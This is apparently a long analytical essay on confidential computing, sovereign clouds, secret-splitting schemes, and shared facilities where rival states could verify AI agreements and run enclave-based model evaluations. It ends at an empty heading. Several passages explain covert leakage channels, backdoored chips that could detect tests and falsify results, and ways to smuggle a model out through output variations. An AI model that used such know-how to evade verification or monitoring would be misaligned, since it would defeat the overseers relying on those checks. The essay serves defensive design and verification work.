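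Orange is one of Bleu's parent companies. While Bleu was still working towards the qualification, Orange Business began moving 70 percent of its internal systems to Bleu but chose another cloud, Cloud Avenue, for critical data, according to Converge Digest.

Delos, the German counterpart to Bleu, is a cooperation between SAP and Microsoft, according to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*. SAP owns Delos, which runs Microsoft's cloud software for German public authorities. Like Bleu, Delos is a local operator that depends on Microsoft to write the updates.

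Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. It has German subsidiaries and staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns the subsidiaries and supplies the software and the Nitro hardware. BSI is working with Amazon on technical standards for operational separation, as described in Amazon's *AWS and BSI sign cooperation agreement to advance cybersecurity and digital sovereignty*. Even if that separation is good, full ownership by an American company exceeds SecNumCloud's 24 percent limit. Amazon can also replace the subsidiaries' managers if local staff refuse its orders.

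Some French politicians and cloud companies also consider S3NS and Bleu too dependent. A written question in the Assemblée nationale called them French in appearance only. Philippe Miltin, who runs the French cloud company Outscale, told the same parliamentary inquiry that legal, operational and technological dependence are separate problems (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2026). S3NS largely deals with legal and operational dependence but remains technologically dependent. Outscale instead developed its own cloud management software from open-source components.

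Strubel answered that every SecNumCloud service uses some non-European technology, so the useful question is who operates the service. In Strubel's view, a foreign supplier with no role in daily operations cannot simply turn the service off. It could stop sending updates, though, and Strubel admitted that security would then deteriorate quickly in any cloud. Strubel also said that nobody in Europe has a solution to a general cut-off of American or Chinese technology.

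None of this guarantees that a customer can run an enclave clean room on a sovereign cloud. Thales describes strict compartmentalisation, widespread encryption and constant monitoring at S3NS, but no enclaves. The SecNumCloud qualification is not evidence that S3NS has them, because it does not aim to protect customers from the operator. If S3NS did offer Google's clean-room product, with the attestation verifier and key service inside its isolated copy of Google's cloud, one company would still perform all four functions, and the customer's trusted third party would be French instead of American.

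The processor would remain foreign too. ANSSI names AMD, Arm and Intel as the main vendors of enclave technology, and none of them has its headquarters in the EU. A French customer who checks an Intel or AMD attestation report therefore still relies on an American company's root key. A customer who used Nitro Enclaves on the AWS European Sovereign Cloud would rely on Amazon for both the attestation and the machine. The European Commission's scheme for assessing clouds covers whether processors come from the EU or at least have a transparent origin, according to heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*.

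### China's domestic processors

China has gone further than Europe because it has its own server processors with enclave functions. Hygon, a Chinese chip company that started from a licensed AMD design, sells processors with China Secure Virtualization (CSV). Like AMD's SEV, CSV protects a whole virtual machine, but its attestation reports lead back to a root key belonging to Hygon. A Chinese ministry that checks a report therefore relies on a Chinese manufacturer, whereas a French ministry would rely on an American one.

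China also has large domestic clouds. NCSC mentions Alibaba's Enclave VM as a service similar to those of the American providers, and Huawei offers enclaves on its own cloud and signs their attestation itself. Alibaba has also rented out enclaves on Intel processors, so a customer who wants a Chinese chip as well as a Chinese operator has to check both.

With a domestic operator and Hygon processors, a Chinese ministry can keep custody, host software and the root key under Chinese law. This addresses much of the threat from ANSSI's fourth attacker, at least when that attacker is a foreign government pressuring the manufacturer. The ministry no longer has to worry that the US government could order a false certificate. However, the chip is no harder to attack, and Hygon's engineers could make the same mistakes as AMD's.

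### When the other participant is a foreign state

If the Chinese ministry invited an American agency to combine secret data on those machines, a Chinese company would control the building, the software and the key that certifies the processor. That control reassured the ministry, but it would alarm the agency. More inspections by Chinese regulators would not help, because the regulators belong to the state that the agency is worried about. Moving the work to Google's servers in Virginia would give the ministry the same problem.

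A French operator has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A French ministry has good reasons to trust it, since its staff work in France, its contracts fall under EU law, and a French agency certifies it. But an American agency that shared a clean room with that ministry would be using a service that, by Strubel's account, does not claim to protect customers from the operator.

Strubel told the inquiry that governments should look at the levers a foreign state holds over them, whatever its present intentions, because technology choices last 20 or 30 years and alliances may not last that long. An American or Chinese official could use the same argument to reject S3NS, since France is a foreign state to them.

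A nationally controlled operator works much better among participants who already share a legal system. Two French hospitals lose nothing by relying on a French operator, and two banks in different EU countries can probably agree on one. Common French and German criteria might make such an operator acceptable to more participants, although governments are more cautious about their own secrets. A June 2026 joint paper on digital sovereignty, published by the German digital ministry (BMDS, 2026), excludes defence and national security.

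Even for those participants, the case for a national operator depends on several conditions. Either enclaves must remain too weak to keep out a hostile operator, or the risk of a shutdown must be serious enough to justify local ownership by itself. The operator must be able to spot a malicious update among thousands a day, and must keep receiving honest ones. Unless the country makes its own processors, a foreign chip maker must also keep its root key from its own government. Customers must be willing to pay the higher prices that Strubel expects for European services. Between rival states, one side would still have no reason to trust the operator if all these conditions were met.

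## The case for dividing trust among several providers

Two parties that cannot agree on one trustworthy host might still agree that three particular hosts will not all conspire. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon each hold one piece of a secret, and all three pieces are needed to recover it, a thief at Google needs accomplices at both other companies. The parties therefore do not have to trust any single host to be honest.

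*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a Ritual engineer, points out that extra hosts make answers more reliable but secrets less safe. If three hosts run the same program on the same data, one honest host is enough to expose a false answer, because its output will differ from the others'. But all three have the data, and a thief can attack whichever is weakest. To gain secrecy from extra hosts, the parties have to split the secret among them.

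### The arithmetic of three hosts

Suppose a secret is stored across three hosts, and an attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of compromising each one. If every host has a full copy, compromising any one of them leaks the secret, so the probability of a leak is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. If the secret is split into three pieces, one per host, and any two are enough to rebuild it, the probability is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725 percent. If all three pieces are needed, it is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent.

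Dividing trust makes the system less reliable, because the owners need the pieces too. If each host also has a 5 percent chance of being out of service or refusing to cooperate, the chance that the owners can't get every piece they need rises with the number of hosts they depend on.

| Arrangement | Secret leaks | Work halts | Secret leaks, with a further 1% chance that one government orders all the hosts to cooperate |
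|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 5% | 5% | 5.95% |
| Full copy at each of three hosts | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 15.1% |
| Any two of three pieces suffice | 0.725% | 0.725% | 1.72% |
| All three pieces needed | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 1.01% |

The last column shows how much the benefit of splitting a secret depends on the providers' independence. A 1 percent chance of a common order makes the safest arrangement about 80 times more likely to leak. If the parties fear only such an order, and its probability is 5 percent, the split secret leaks with probability 5 percent, as it would at a single host. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all American, so a foreign ministry that worries mainly about the American government gains very little by splitting its secret among them.

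Hosts can also fail together for ordinary reasons, such as a flaw in a processor they all use. S3NS and Google are different companies in different countries, but a backdoor in Google's software that S3NS failed to spot could compromise both.

### Keys held outside the host

The simplest way to involve a second organisation is to have it hold the decryption key while the cloud provider stores the data. "Bring your own key" does not achieve this because, as ANSSI noted, the customer uploads the key to the provider's own key service, so the provider still has both the ciphertext and a working key.

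With an external key manager, the master key stays on equipment that the customer or another firm runs. The host stores only the encrypted dataset and an encrypted copy of the data key that unlocks it. When an enclave starts, it sends that copy to the manager, which checks the enclave's attestation and decrypts the data key. The manager then encrypts its reply so that only the enclave can read it, as AWS's key service does. If the manager instead returned the plain data key to one of the host's ordinary services, the host could read the data for as long as it had that key.

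While the data are in storage, a thief has to compromise both the host and the key manager. Using the 5 percent figure, the probability of this is 0.25 percent. Once the enclave has the key, the thief needs only the host and a way into the enclave. The owner can refuse to release the key next time but cannot take back a key the host has already stolen. External key management therefore protects an archive much better than it protects a running computation.

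### Splitting the key

The owners can divide the key into shares instead of giving all of it to one outside manager. To make any two of three shares sufficient, they can hide the key as the starting height of a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic is on a clock with 11 hours (real systems use a far larger number). The owners pick a random slope, say 3, and give the three hosts the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 2 and 5. Any two hosts can combine their points to find the line and recover the 7, but one point alone reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a slope that would pass through that point.

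Google Cloud suggests using Confidential Space to combine key shares. Alice, Bob and other owners each hold a share of a private key, so none of them can decrypt the dataset alone. An approved program assembles the key inside a confidential virtual machine. This protects the owners from one another, but it puts the complete key and the readable data together on one machine in Google's custody. An attacker who can open that enclave does not need to steal any shares, even if they were previously stored across three rival clouds.

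### Signal's three clouds

Signal, the encrypted messaging app, has built the clearest example of a secret divided among clouds. Its users need a way to recover their keys if they lose their phones, but Signal does not want to be able to read those keys. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the third version of Signal's Secure Value Recovery, SVR3, which used Intel SGX enclaves at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP machines at Google, and Nitro Enclaves at Amazon. An attacker had to break all three to get users' secrets.

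To recover a key, the user types a PIN. The phone disguises the PIN and sends it to an enclave in each of the three clouds. Each enclave transforms the disguised PIN using its own secret number and returns the result, without learning the PIN or whether it was right. The phone needs all three results to rebuild the key.

Since people choose short PINs, the enclaves also have to limit guesses. Each one deletes its secret number for a user after a fixed number of requests. Each guess takes one request to each of the three enclaves, so if the limit is ten, an attacker gets ten guesses. An attacker who had broken all three clouds could ignore the limit and try every PIN, which would take almost no time for a four-digit PIN.

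Someone with physical access might try to get more guesses by restoring an enclave's memory to an earlier state, which would reset the counter. Signal therefore ran a group of machines in each cloud that had to agree on every count. An attacker would have had to roll back more than two of them at once.

Recovery took only 365 milliseconds, and the servers cost only a quarter of a cent per user per year, which would be about $1.25 million a year for the 500 million users the deployment had room for. The main drawback was lower availability, because recovery needed all three clouds and a failure at any one of them blocked it. Signal accepted this because most users still have the key on their phones and could make a new backup.

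Signal considered dividing the job among separate organisations, but Connell and colleagues write that reliable and trustworthy ones are difficult and expensive to find. Signal therefore ran all three parts itself and relied on attestation to show users' apps which code was running. Its threat model covers a malicious insider at Signal, someone who controls the hardware at one cloud, and an outside hacker. It omits a government with authority over all three clouds, although all three providers are American.

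By July 2024 Signal had deployed an initial version of SVR3 to millions of users and was rolling out the rest, but it abandoned the system less than a year later. openSUSE's *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal*, a change log for the code library that Signal's apps share, records that SVR3 was removed from the library's connections to the apps in January 2025 and from the library altogether by April. Signal also deleted a field for SVR3 credentials from its server code that January. In February 2026 it was still updating the enclaves for SVR2, the previous version, which relies on a single trust domain. The log does not explain whether Signal dropped SVR3 because of cost, reliability or something else. But if Signal, with its strong security engineers and unusually committed users, did not keep a three-cloud system going, an ordinary clean-room customer might struggle to.

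SVR3 could also reassemble the secret on the user's own phone, because the user was entitled to know it. A clean room lacks this advantage, since two rival banks have no device that both would trust with both customer lists.

### Google's two coordinators

Google used split keys for a task closer to a clean room's. Its Privacy Sandbox project tried to replace third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people across websites. Browsers sent encrypted reports about which advertisements had led to purchases. An advertising technology company ran Google's Aggregation Service in an enclave to turn these reports into totals.

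Two coordinators controlled the keys, according to Accenture, the consulting firm that Google paid to run one of them. Google ran the other. Each held part of the decryption key and a complete copy of a ledger of processed reports. According to Google's *Coordinator Purpose In Aggregation Service*, the private keys were available only inside an enclave. The service needed permission to process a batch before producing a total, and the job failed if the ledger showed that the batch had already used up its allowance. Without this rule, an advertiser could have repeatedly run slightly different batches and worked out individual people's behaviour from the differences.

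NCC Group reviewed the system at Google's request. Google's *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service* reports that NCC Group found no flaws in the design and no significant issue that would let an advertising company or other malicious party obtain a complete key.

With two coordinators, neither Google nor Accenture could decrypt the reports with only its own part of the key. This improves on Confidential Space's default, in which Google alone controls key release, though Accenture was a contractor that Google chose and paid. The design did less to address the risk from whoever has custody of the machines. For customers on AWS, the parts of the key were combined in an enclave on Amazon's machines, so anyone who could break that enclave could read the reports without help from either coordinator.

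Google was still extending the arrangement when it abandoned the wider project. Its status page, *Aggregation Service*, lists independent coordinators as available on both AWS and Google Cloud, with cross-cloud key services expected in the first half of 2025. In October 2025, Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* announced the retirement of the tools that fed the service, citing low adoption. Turner (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave late December as the end date for the server-side totals. Chrome had decided to keep third-party cookies, which left advertisers with little reason to use a more private substitute. The coordinators shut down because demand for the product had disappeared, which is not evidence against splitting keys.

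### Two-Way Confidential VMs

Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) appear to address the single-enclave problem directly in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*. They observe that an ordinary confidential virtual machine hides its contents from the host but treats everything inside as mutually trusted. Their design adds a second layer of isolation that also protects each party's code and data from the other parties' code.

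The parties first agree on a Commitment Manifest, which lists the participants, the pieces of code each will supply, the data each piece may read, and who receives each output. A control program inside the virtual machine accepts the manifest and rejects any later replacement. It signs the manifest with a key created inside the machine, and the processor's attestation report covers that key. Each party checks the report and the manifest before sending anything. The pieces of code then run in separate compartments built with WebAssembly, a format designed to let browsers run untrusted programs safely.

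Thijsman and colleagues argue that this is stricter than Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, where the rules mainly control what crosses the outer boundary and participants can vote to change them. The extra protection adds fairly little running time to some tasks. With both layers switched on, matrix arithmetic took 6 percent longer than on an unprotected virtual machine, and a small model that recognises handwritten digits took 14 percent longer. Database tasks that access scattered memory locations took about twice as long.

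The manifest would help Secundus Bank, which otherwise relies on its audit to make sure that Primus's program does not send the customer list where it should not go. But a program that compares two lists has to read both and write a result, and Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code could hide secrets in an output it is allowed to write. They suggest filters to inspect the outputs but have not built them.

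The design reduces the parties' need to trust each other, but they still have to trust the host about as much as before. It treats the host as hostile, but relies on AMD's SEV-SNP for protection against it, as an ordinary confidential virtual machine does. Thijsman and colleagues leave physical attacks to the chip platform, and note that the recent ones require the host's owner to be malicious as an organisation. Someone who does not trust Google is worried about that very possibility. The host can also stop the machine halfway or refuse to start it.

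### Computing on data that stay split

Secure multi-party computation avoids the single enclave because the data stay in pieces while the hosts work on them, so no machine ever has the readable data. Google Cloud uses "multi-party computation" differently, to describe a program that decrypts two owners' data inside one Confidential Space machine.

Adding numbers that have been split among hosts is easy. Suppose two brokers want to know how much a client has borrowed from them in total. One has lent 40 and the other 25, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum. The first broker splits 40 into 71, 55 and 14, which add up to 140. The second splits 25 into 12, 90 and 23, which add up to 125. Each of three hosts receives one number from each broker and adds them, giving 83, 45 and 37. These add up to 165, so the total loan is 65. No host learns either broker's loan, and even two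 hosts together could not work one out, because the third host's number could be anything.

Multiplication is much harder. To multiply two split numbers, the hosts need the product of every piece of the first with every piece of the second. In this scheme, the two pieces are usually on different machines, so the hosts have to exchange disguised numbers to calculate those products. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token (roughly a word), as well as other operations that are even harder to do on split data.

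*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran a seven-billion-parameter model across three servers and took about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. The result is three years old and newer systems are probably faster, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave a 25-minute wait, and today's leading models are far larger. *PUMA* also assumes that the servers follow the protocol and that no two collude, so its secrecy matches the 0.725 percent row in the table, not the 0.0125 percent row.

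Thijsman and colleagues, writing in June 2026, still describe multi-party computation as several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary execution, though they did not measure it themselves. They measured a related method, fully homomorphic encryption, in which one host computes directly on ciphertext. They write that multiplying a small matrix by a vector took about 100,000 times as long with this method as in their enclave, but their results table gives an overhead of 418,000 percent, or about 4,200 times. Either figure rules out fully homomorphic encryption for a large model.

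For simpler questions, splitting the data is already practical. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, from May 2026, describes a system for Android phones in which small committees of phones share the ability to decrypt. The server can decrypt only a total with random noise added, not any one person's contribution. Cryptographers also have efficient protocols for finding the names that appear on two lists, which is all that Primus and Secundus wanted. The two banks could run one between their own computers, without Google's enclave.

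Rival states could do the same. If an American agency and a Chinese ministry each ran one of two servers, and reading anything required both, each side would only have to trust its own server. Neither government could order both hosts to cooperate. For a count, a sum or a comparison of lists, this arrangement is probably better than any clean room on a rented cloud, though either side could still halt the work by withdrawing.

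But distance makes the method even slower for large AI models. If a model needs 1,000 rounds of messages per token and each round trip across the Pacific takes 150 milliseconds, the network delay alone is two and a half minutes per token, no matter how fast the computers are. Until that changes, two states that want to run a large model on combined secrets have to bring the data together on one machine, and someone has to have custody of it.

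## The case for a facility that rival states check together

If neither state will leave the machine in the other's custody, they could share custody of it in a mutually verified data centre. They would choose the site and guard it together, and each would be able to check the building and everything in it, including the hardware and code.

Supporters have developed this idea mainly for checking that states keep to an agreement on AI. Suppose two states agree not to build models that can help design biological weapons. The inspected state says its new model complies, and the inspecting state wants to test it. The inspected state won't hand over the model, and the inspecting state won't hand over its questions, because the other side could train the model to pass. The test therefore has to bring the model and the questions together on a computer that neither state controls alone. AI companies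 and outside evaluators have a milder version of the same problem and have begun to try enclaves for it.

### Trials on commercial clouds

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran a trial in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the enclave, which ran on Microsoft Azure and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor built for AI work. Neither Anthropic nor the institute risked anything valuable, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. The exercise took 28 minutes, with 71 seconds of computing and the rest spent by people agreeing on what to run.

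In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Their design publishes a signed record that links a model, a set of tests and a score, so that later users can check that their model is the one that was tested. The prototype ran on ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens took about 110 times as long as on a graphics processor without an enclave, and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12.

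Google DeepMind went further by putting a real company secret into the enclave. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced that outsiders had tested a Gemini model in Google's Confidential Space. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

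| Trial | Cloud | Chips | Model | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | Microsoft Azure | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | GPT-2, as a stand-in | Five rows of a biology dataset, as a stand-in |
| Cambridge prototype, 2025 | AWS | Nitro Enclaves | Llama 3.1, a compressed open model | Samples from three public benchmarks |
| Google DeepMind with AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore, 2026 | Google Cloud | NVIDIA H100 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a company secret | Unpublished prompts |

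In the *Double Blind Evals* technical report on the Google trial, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) also explain how each side can hide part of its code. A party may black out sensitive passages of the program that the other side audits, and the enclave guarantees that the hidden code calls only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. Whoever rents the enclave gets one special power, the ability to switch it off.

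However, Google owned both the model and the building, so the evaluators were hiding their questions from Google on Google's own machines. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. That's a reasonable risk for a benchmark, because someone can write new questions if the old ones leak.

The method also does not yet cover the largest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observed in January that confidential evaluations had covered only a small language model and needed significant efficiency gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a real product, but one of Google's lighter models. NIST, the American standards agency, has its own collaboration that will use OpenMined's software, so more trials are likely.

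All three trials used American clouds and chips from American companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a much harsher case, in which a government organises the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user against the inspecting state. A promise that the provider and the chip maker will not collude is worth little in that case. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

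### A working site and a neutral site

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) contains the fullest plan for a shared facility. The plan uses two data centres, and both states check the hardware in each. The inspected state does its ordinary AI work in one, on its own territory. The other is on neutral ground and is used for checking.

1. The inspected state trains or runs its models at home. Equipment in the building hashes the data involved, and both states receive the hashes. These commit the inspected state to the data without revealing it.

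2. When a check is due, the inspected state sends the underlying records, encrypted, to the neutral site.

3. Machines at the neutral site decrypt the records inside an enclave and hash them again. If the hashes match, the records are the ones the inspected state committed to.

4. The inspecting state's secret tests run on the records.

5. Both states receive the verdict, and the neutral site deletes the data in a way that both can verify.

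Harack and colleagues know of no system that fully achieves this, but think existing hardware could come close. The plan works only for rules that software can test. It also works less well for AI that uses the internet, because the AI can exchange data with machines that nobody has checked.

The neutral site alone would be enough for a clean room. An American agency and a Chinese ministry could each send it encrypted data and let an agreed program combine the two datasets. Unlike in Confidential Space, both states would have custody of the machines and review the software. Each could check the attestation for itself and release its own key.

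### Checking the building

Inspectors would do best to start during construction, while they can still see inside the walls. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that nuclear plants have no hidden rooms or piping.

In Harack and colleagues' plan, inspectors then compare every machine, its configuration and its cables with an agreed list. After that, cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers do most of the monitoring. They can detect someone opening a server without revealing what the server is computing. Inspectors return when a machine needs replacing, when one state suspects cheating, and sometimes at random.

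The sensors can leak data. Someone who measures a graphics processor's power use a thousand times a second may be able to extract data from it, even if it is running an enclave. Harack and colleagues would therefore release only aggregate readings, or analyse the detailed ones inside the enclave.

Both states would also read the source code, and attestation would confirm that the machines run it. Harack and colleagues favour developing the checking system jointly or in public, with large cash prizes for anyone who finds a flaw, since even the United States and China could miss one. This seems wise, and the checking code can be public as long as the data and the test questions stay secret.

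The facility must also prevent secrets from leaking out. The states could cut it off from all networks and have couriers bring in encrypted files, with the keys travelling separately. This is very secure, but neither state can watch the monitoring equipment from outside. They could instead allow a network connection and use two keys, one from each state, to encrypt everything that leaves. In either case, someone could try to smuggle in a transmitter, and transmitters keep getting smaller.

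### Where it would stand and who would guard it

An embassy's own country usually guards it, but the host country can still storm the building, decide what equipment goes in and listen for signals coming out. A data centre in Virginia or Shanghai would have the same problem, however many foreign guards it had. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer a host country that isn't strongly aligned with either side.

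A third country or an international institution would run the site, and both rivals would control it physically through layers of security checks. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device with memory, without asking the other, if someone attacked the building.

The right to wipe protects secrets but makes the site less reliable, since either state could end the work at any moment. The host could also threaten to shut the site down to extract concessions. Harack and colleagues suggest building sites in several countries to weaken that threat. But each additional site would need guarding, and keeping a full copy of the data at each one would make a leak more likely.

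If software cannot settle a dispute, human assessors could enter the site, examine part of the data and report a single bit, such as whether the inspected state had complied. They might signal the answer with a flag visible to both sides from far outside the building. An assessor's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be wiped, so an extreme version of the plan has assessors live in isolation for years afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases and would keep it for emergencies.

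### Checking the chips

Inspectors can open a server and check for added parts, but they can't check a modern processor the same way. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip, or to prove that two chips are identical. The chip meant to protect everyone's secrets could therefore contain an undetected backdoor.

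The destructive method is slow but well established. Companies already use it to study failures and settle patent disputes. Technicians strip the chip one layer at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. Baker and colleagues say inspectors could save time by stripping many copies of the chip to different depths and scanning them all at once.

Since inspection ruins the chip, the states can inspect only a sample. Suppose they draw 1,000 chips at random for the facility from a commercial stock of 100,000, and a saboteur has altered 1 percent of the stock. The facility would get about ten bad chips. If the states also draw 300 chips at random and destroy them in inspection, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip, assuming they can recognise it. If the saboteur alters only one chip, the inspectors will almost certainly miss it,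 but it has only a 1 percent chance of ending up in the facility. The draw must be random because a supplier who knew which chips were going to the facility could put a single bad one among them, and sampling would probably miss it.

Sampling does not help if the backdoor is part of the original design, because every chip would then have it. The inspectors would need the designer's plans, and would have to check that the chip matches the plans and that the plans contain no backdoor. Companies such as NVIDIA and the manufacturer TSMC guard this information closely, and their governments would probably resist sharing it with a rival.

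Even full access might not be enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 survey of these methods by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A designer may unknowingly buy a sabotaged block of circuitry. Someone at the factory can change the impurities that make a transistor work, or swap the silicon inside the package. Software updates cannot repair hardware that has been sabotaged in these ways.

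A simpler chip is easier to check. Inspectors can reliably image older chips that have one layer and much larger features, and open-source designs already exist for the small security circuits that store keys and check software. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would have to make sure such a circuit controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy. But a chip simple enough to check will probably be much too slow to run a large AI model. The states could use simple chips as guards and leave the heavy computing to fast chips that neither state fully trusts.

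### Containing chips that nobody trusts

A chip with a backdoor may have no way to send secrets out of a sealed room. Baker and colleagues apply this idea to "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that each side secures for its own purposes.

The inspecting state supplies, runs and guards the machines in an inner room, so it can trust their results. The inspected state controls an outer room that surrounds the inner one. There, it blocks stray cables and radio waves, perhaps with a large metal cage, searches people as they leave, and watches what the operators see on their screens. The inspected state can then keep its model from leaving even if it distrusts every chip in the inner room. Guards might take bribes, but the inspected state already runs that risk in its own data centres.

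The facility's walls can keep in any data that a chip leaks, but they can't stop the chip from producing false results. This matters when the inspecting state has to rerun work on the same type of chip that the inspected state used, because the chip might detect the test and falsify the result. Baker and colleagues suggest surrounding suspect AI chips with processors and network equipment from a trusted supplier, and repeating some of the work on a different make of chip to see whether the answers roughly agree. Simulating the suspect chip in software would be a stricter check, but one expert they interviewed estimated that it would take around 10,000 times the computing resources of normal running.

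A bad chip could also hide secrets in the answers that the states allow out. If each test yields only a pass or a fail, the chip can leak at most one bit per test. But 256 answers could carry a typical encryption key, so the states would need to limit the total number of answers as well as the length of each.

I find the argument for containment persuasive as far as secrecy is concerned,

 because a wall works whatever is wrong with the chip behind it. The argument is weaker for correctness, where the inspecting state still needs at least some chips that it trusts.

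### A gateway without a shared processor

The inspected state's own data centre needs equipment that hashes its traffic honestly, which raises the same question of trust. Equipment supplied by the inspecting state might copy secrets, while equipment supplied by the inspected state might skip some of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway in which only one side has to trust each processor, because the other side can watch everything that processor sends.

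All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway. The inspecting state's processor hashes this traffic and sends the hashes home along an optical fibre. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the inspected state a copy of that signal. The inspected state computes the same hashes and checks that the fibre carries nothing else. The splitter contains no software or transistors, so there is very little in it to sabotage.

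Network traffic also contains numbers that must be unpredictable for security, and a cheat could hide a message in them, so the two states choose these numbers by a joint coin-flip. Each side's device picks a string of bits and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their strings, and the gateway combines them, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If one side picked 0110 and the other 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can steer the result as long as its rival chose at random. The gateway writes these numbers into the traffic and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that timing carries as little information as possible.

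The gateway cannot show whether the traffic complied with the agreement, because the inspecting state receives only hashes. Someone still has to open a selection of the records, rerun the work and apply the secret tests. This requires a separate secure facility, where the inspected state's readable data and the inspecting state's tests are brought together. The gateway reduces the amount of work done there but does not replace the facility.

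It also leaves a large gap, because AI models do not always give exactly the same answer when they repeat a calculation, and a cheat can hide data in the small variations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors could leak 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and some AI developers have made progress on this.

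### How large the facility would have to be

The neutral site needs to repeat only a random sample of the inspected state's work. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. Cankaya and colleagues point out that this figure does not depend on how much traffic there is.

The example cluster generates 400 million tokens a second. If each record is a 500-token answer, 3,200 records contain 1.6 million tokens, which the cluster produces in 0.004 seconds. The neutral site would therefore need perhaps dozens or hundreds of chips, little more than it takes to run one copy of the model. Exact replay may require some extra work because a data centre processes many answers together. Checking a training run would take more capacity.

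A small site is also much easier to keep secure. Cankaya and colleagues use a failure rate of one per 50,000 processor-hours, based on Meta's experience. At that rate, a site with 10,000 graphics processors would lose one every five hours, while a site with 100 would lose one about every three weeks, and inspectors from both states could watch each replacement.

Random checks are much worse at catching rare violations. If only one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. And sampling keeps the site small only if the states use it just for checking. Two states that wanted to run a large model on all their combined data would need enough machines for the whole computation.

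### What exists and what is still on paper

Enclave evaluations have moved from stand-ins to a real commercial model in two years, but they ran on a company's cloud. The gateway is at a much earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. They still need to test the design on real equipment, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

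The shared facility is likely to take longer. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the projects that states must start early, since most verification methods first need years of research. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin at once, but say some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed small trusted clusters among the things that still needed building.

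Funding was also scarce. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant checking devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. Together, these sums would buy at most about 470 H100 processors at $30,000 each. A government that took the idea seriously could easily spend far more.

The facility would also need a rival state willing to negotiate over which country hosts it, who guards it and who has the right to wipe the machines. The AI dialogue between the United States and China, announced in September 2026, would be an obvious place for those negotiations. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could move computing power onto neutral ground gradually and at the same pace as each other. They could then begin with one small site and secrets whose loss they could tolerate.

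## What attestation proves and who vouches for it

A facility that rival states check together is probably years away, so for now anyone who wants to combine secrets in an enclave has to rely on attestation from a rented machine. Russinovich puts the cloud provider outside the trusted computing base, which assumes that a customer can check the attestation without trusting the provider for any part of it.

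Some regulators already depend on this. gematik, which certifies digital health services in Germany, requires enclaves for electronic patient records. It also requires that the infrastructure provider be technically unable to access the encryption keys or profile users. Eisoldt and colleagues compared requirements like these with what the major cloud providers offered in March 2025 and found a wide gap.

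### Five products compared

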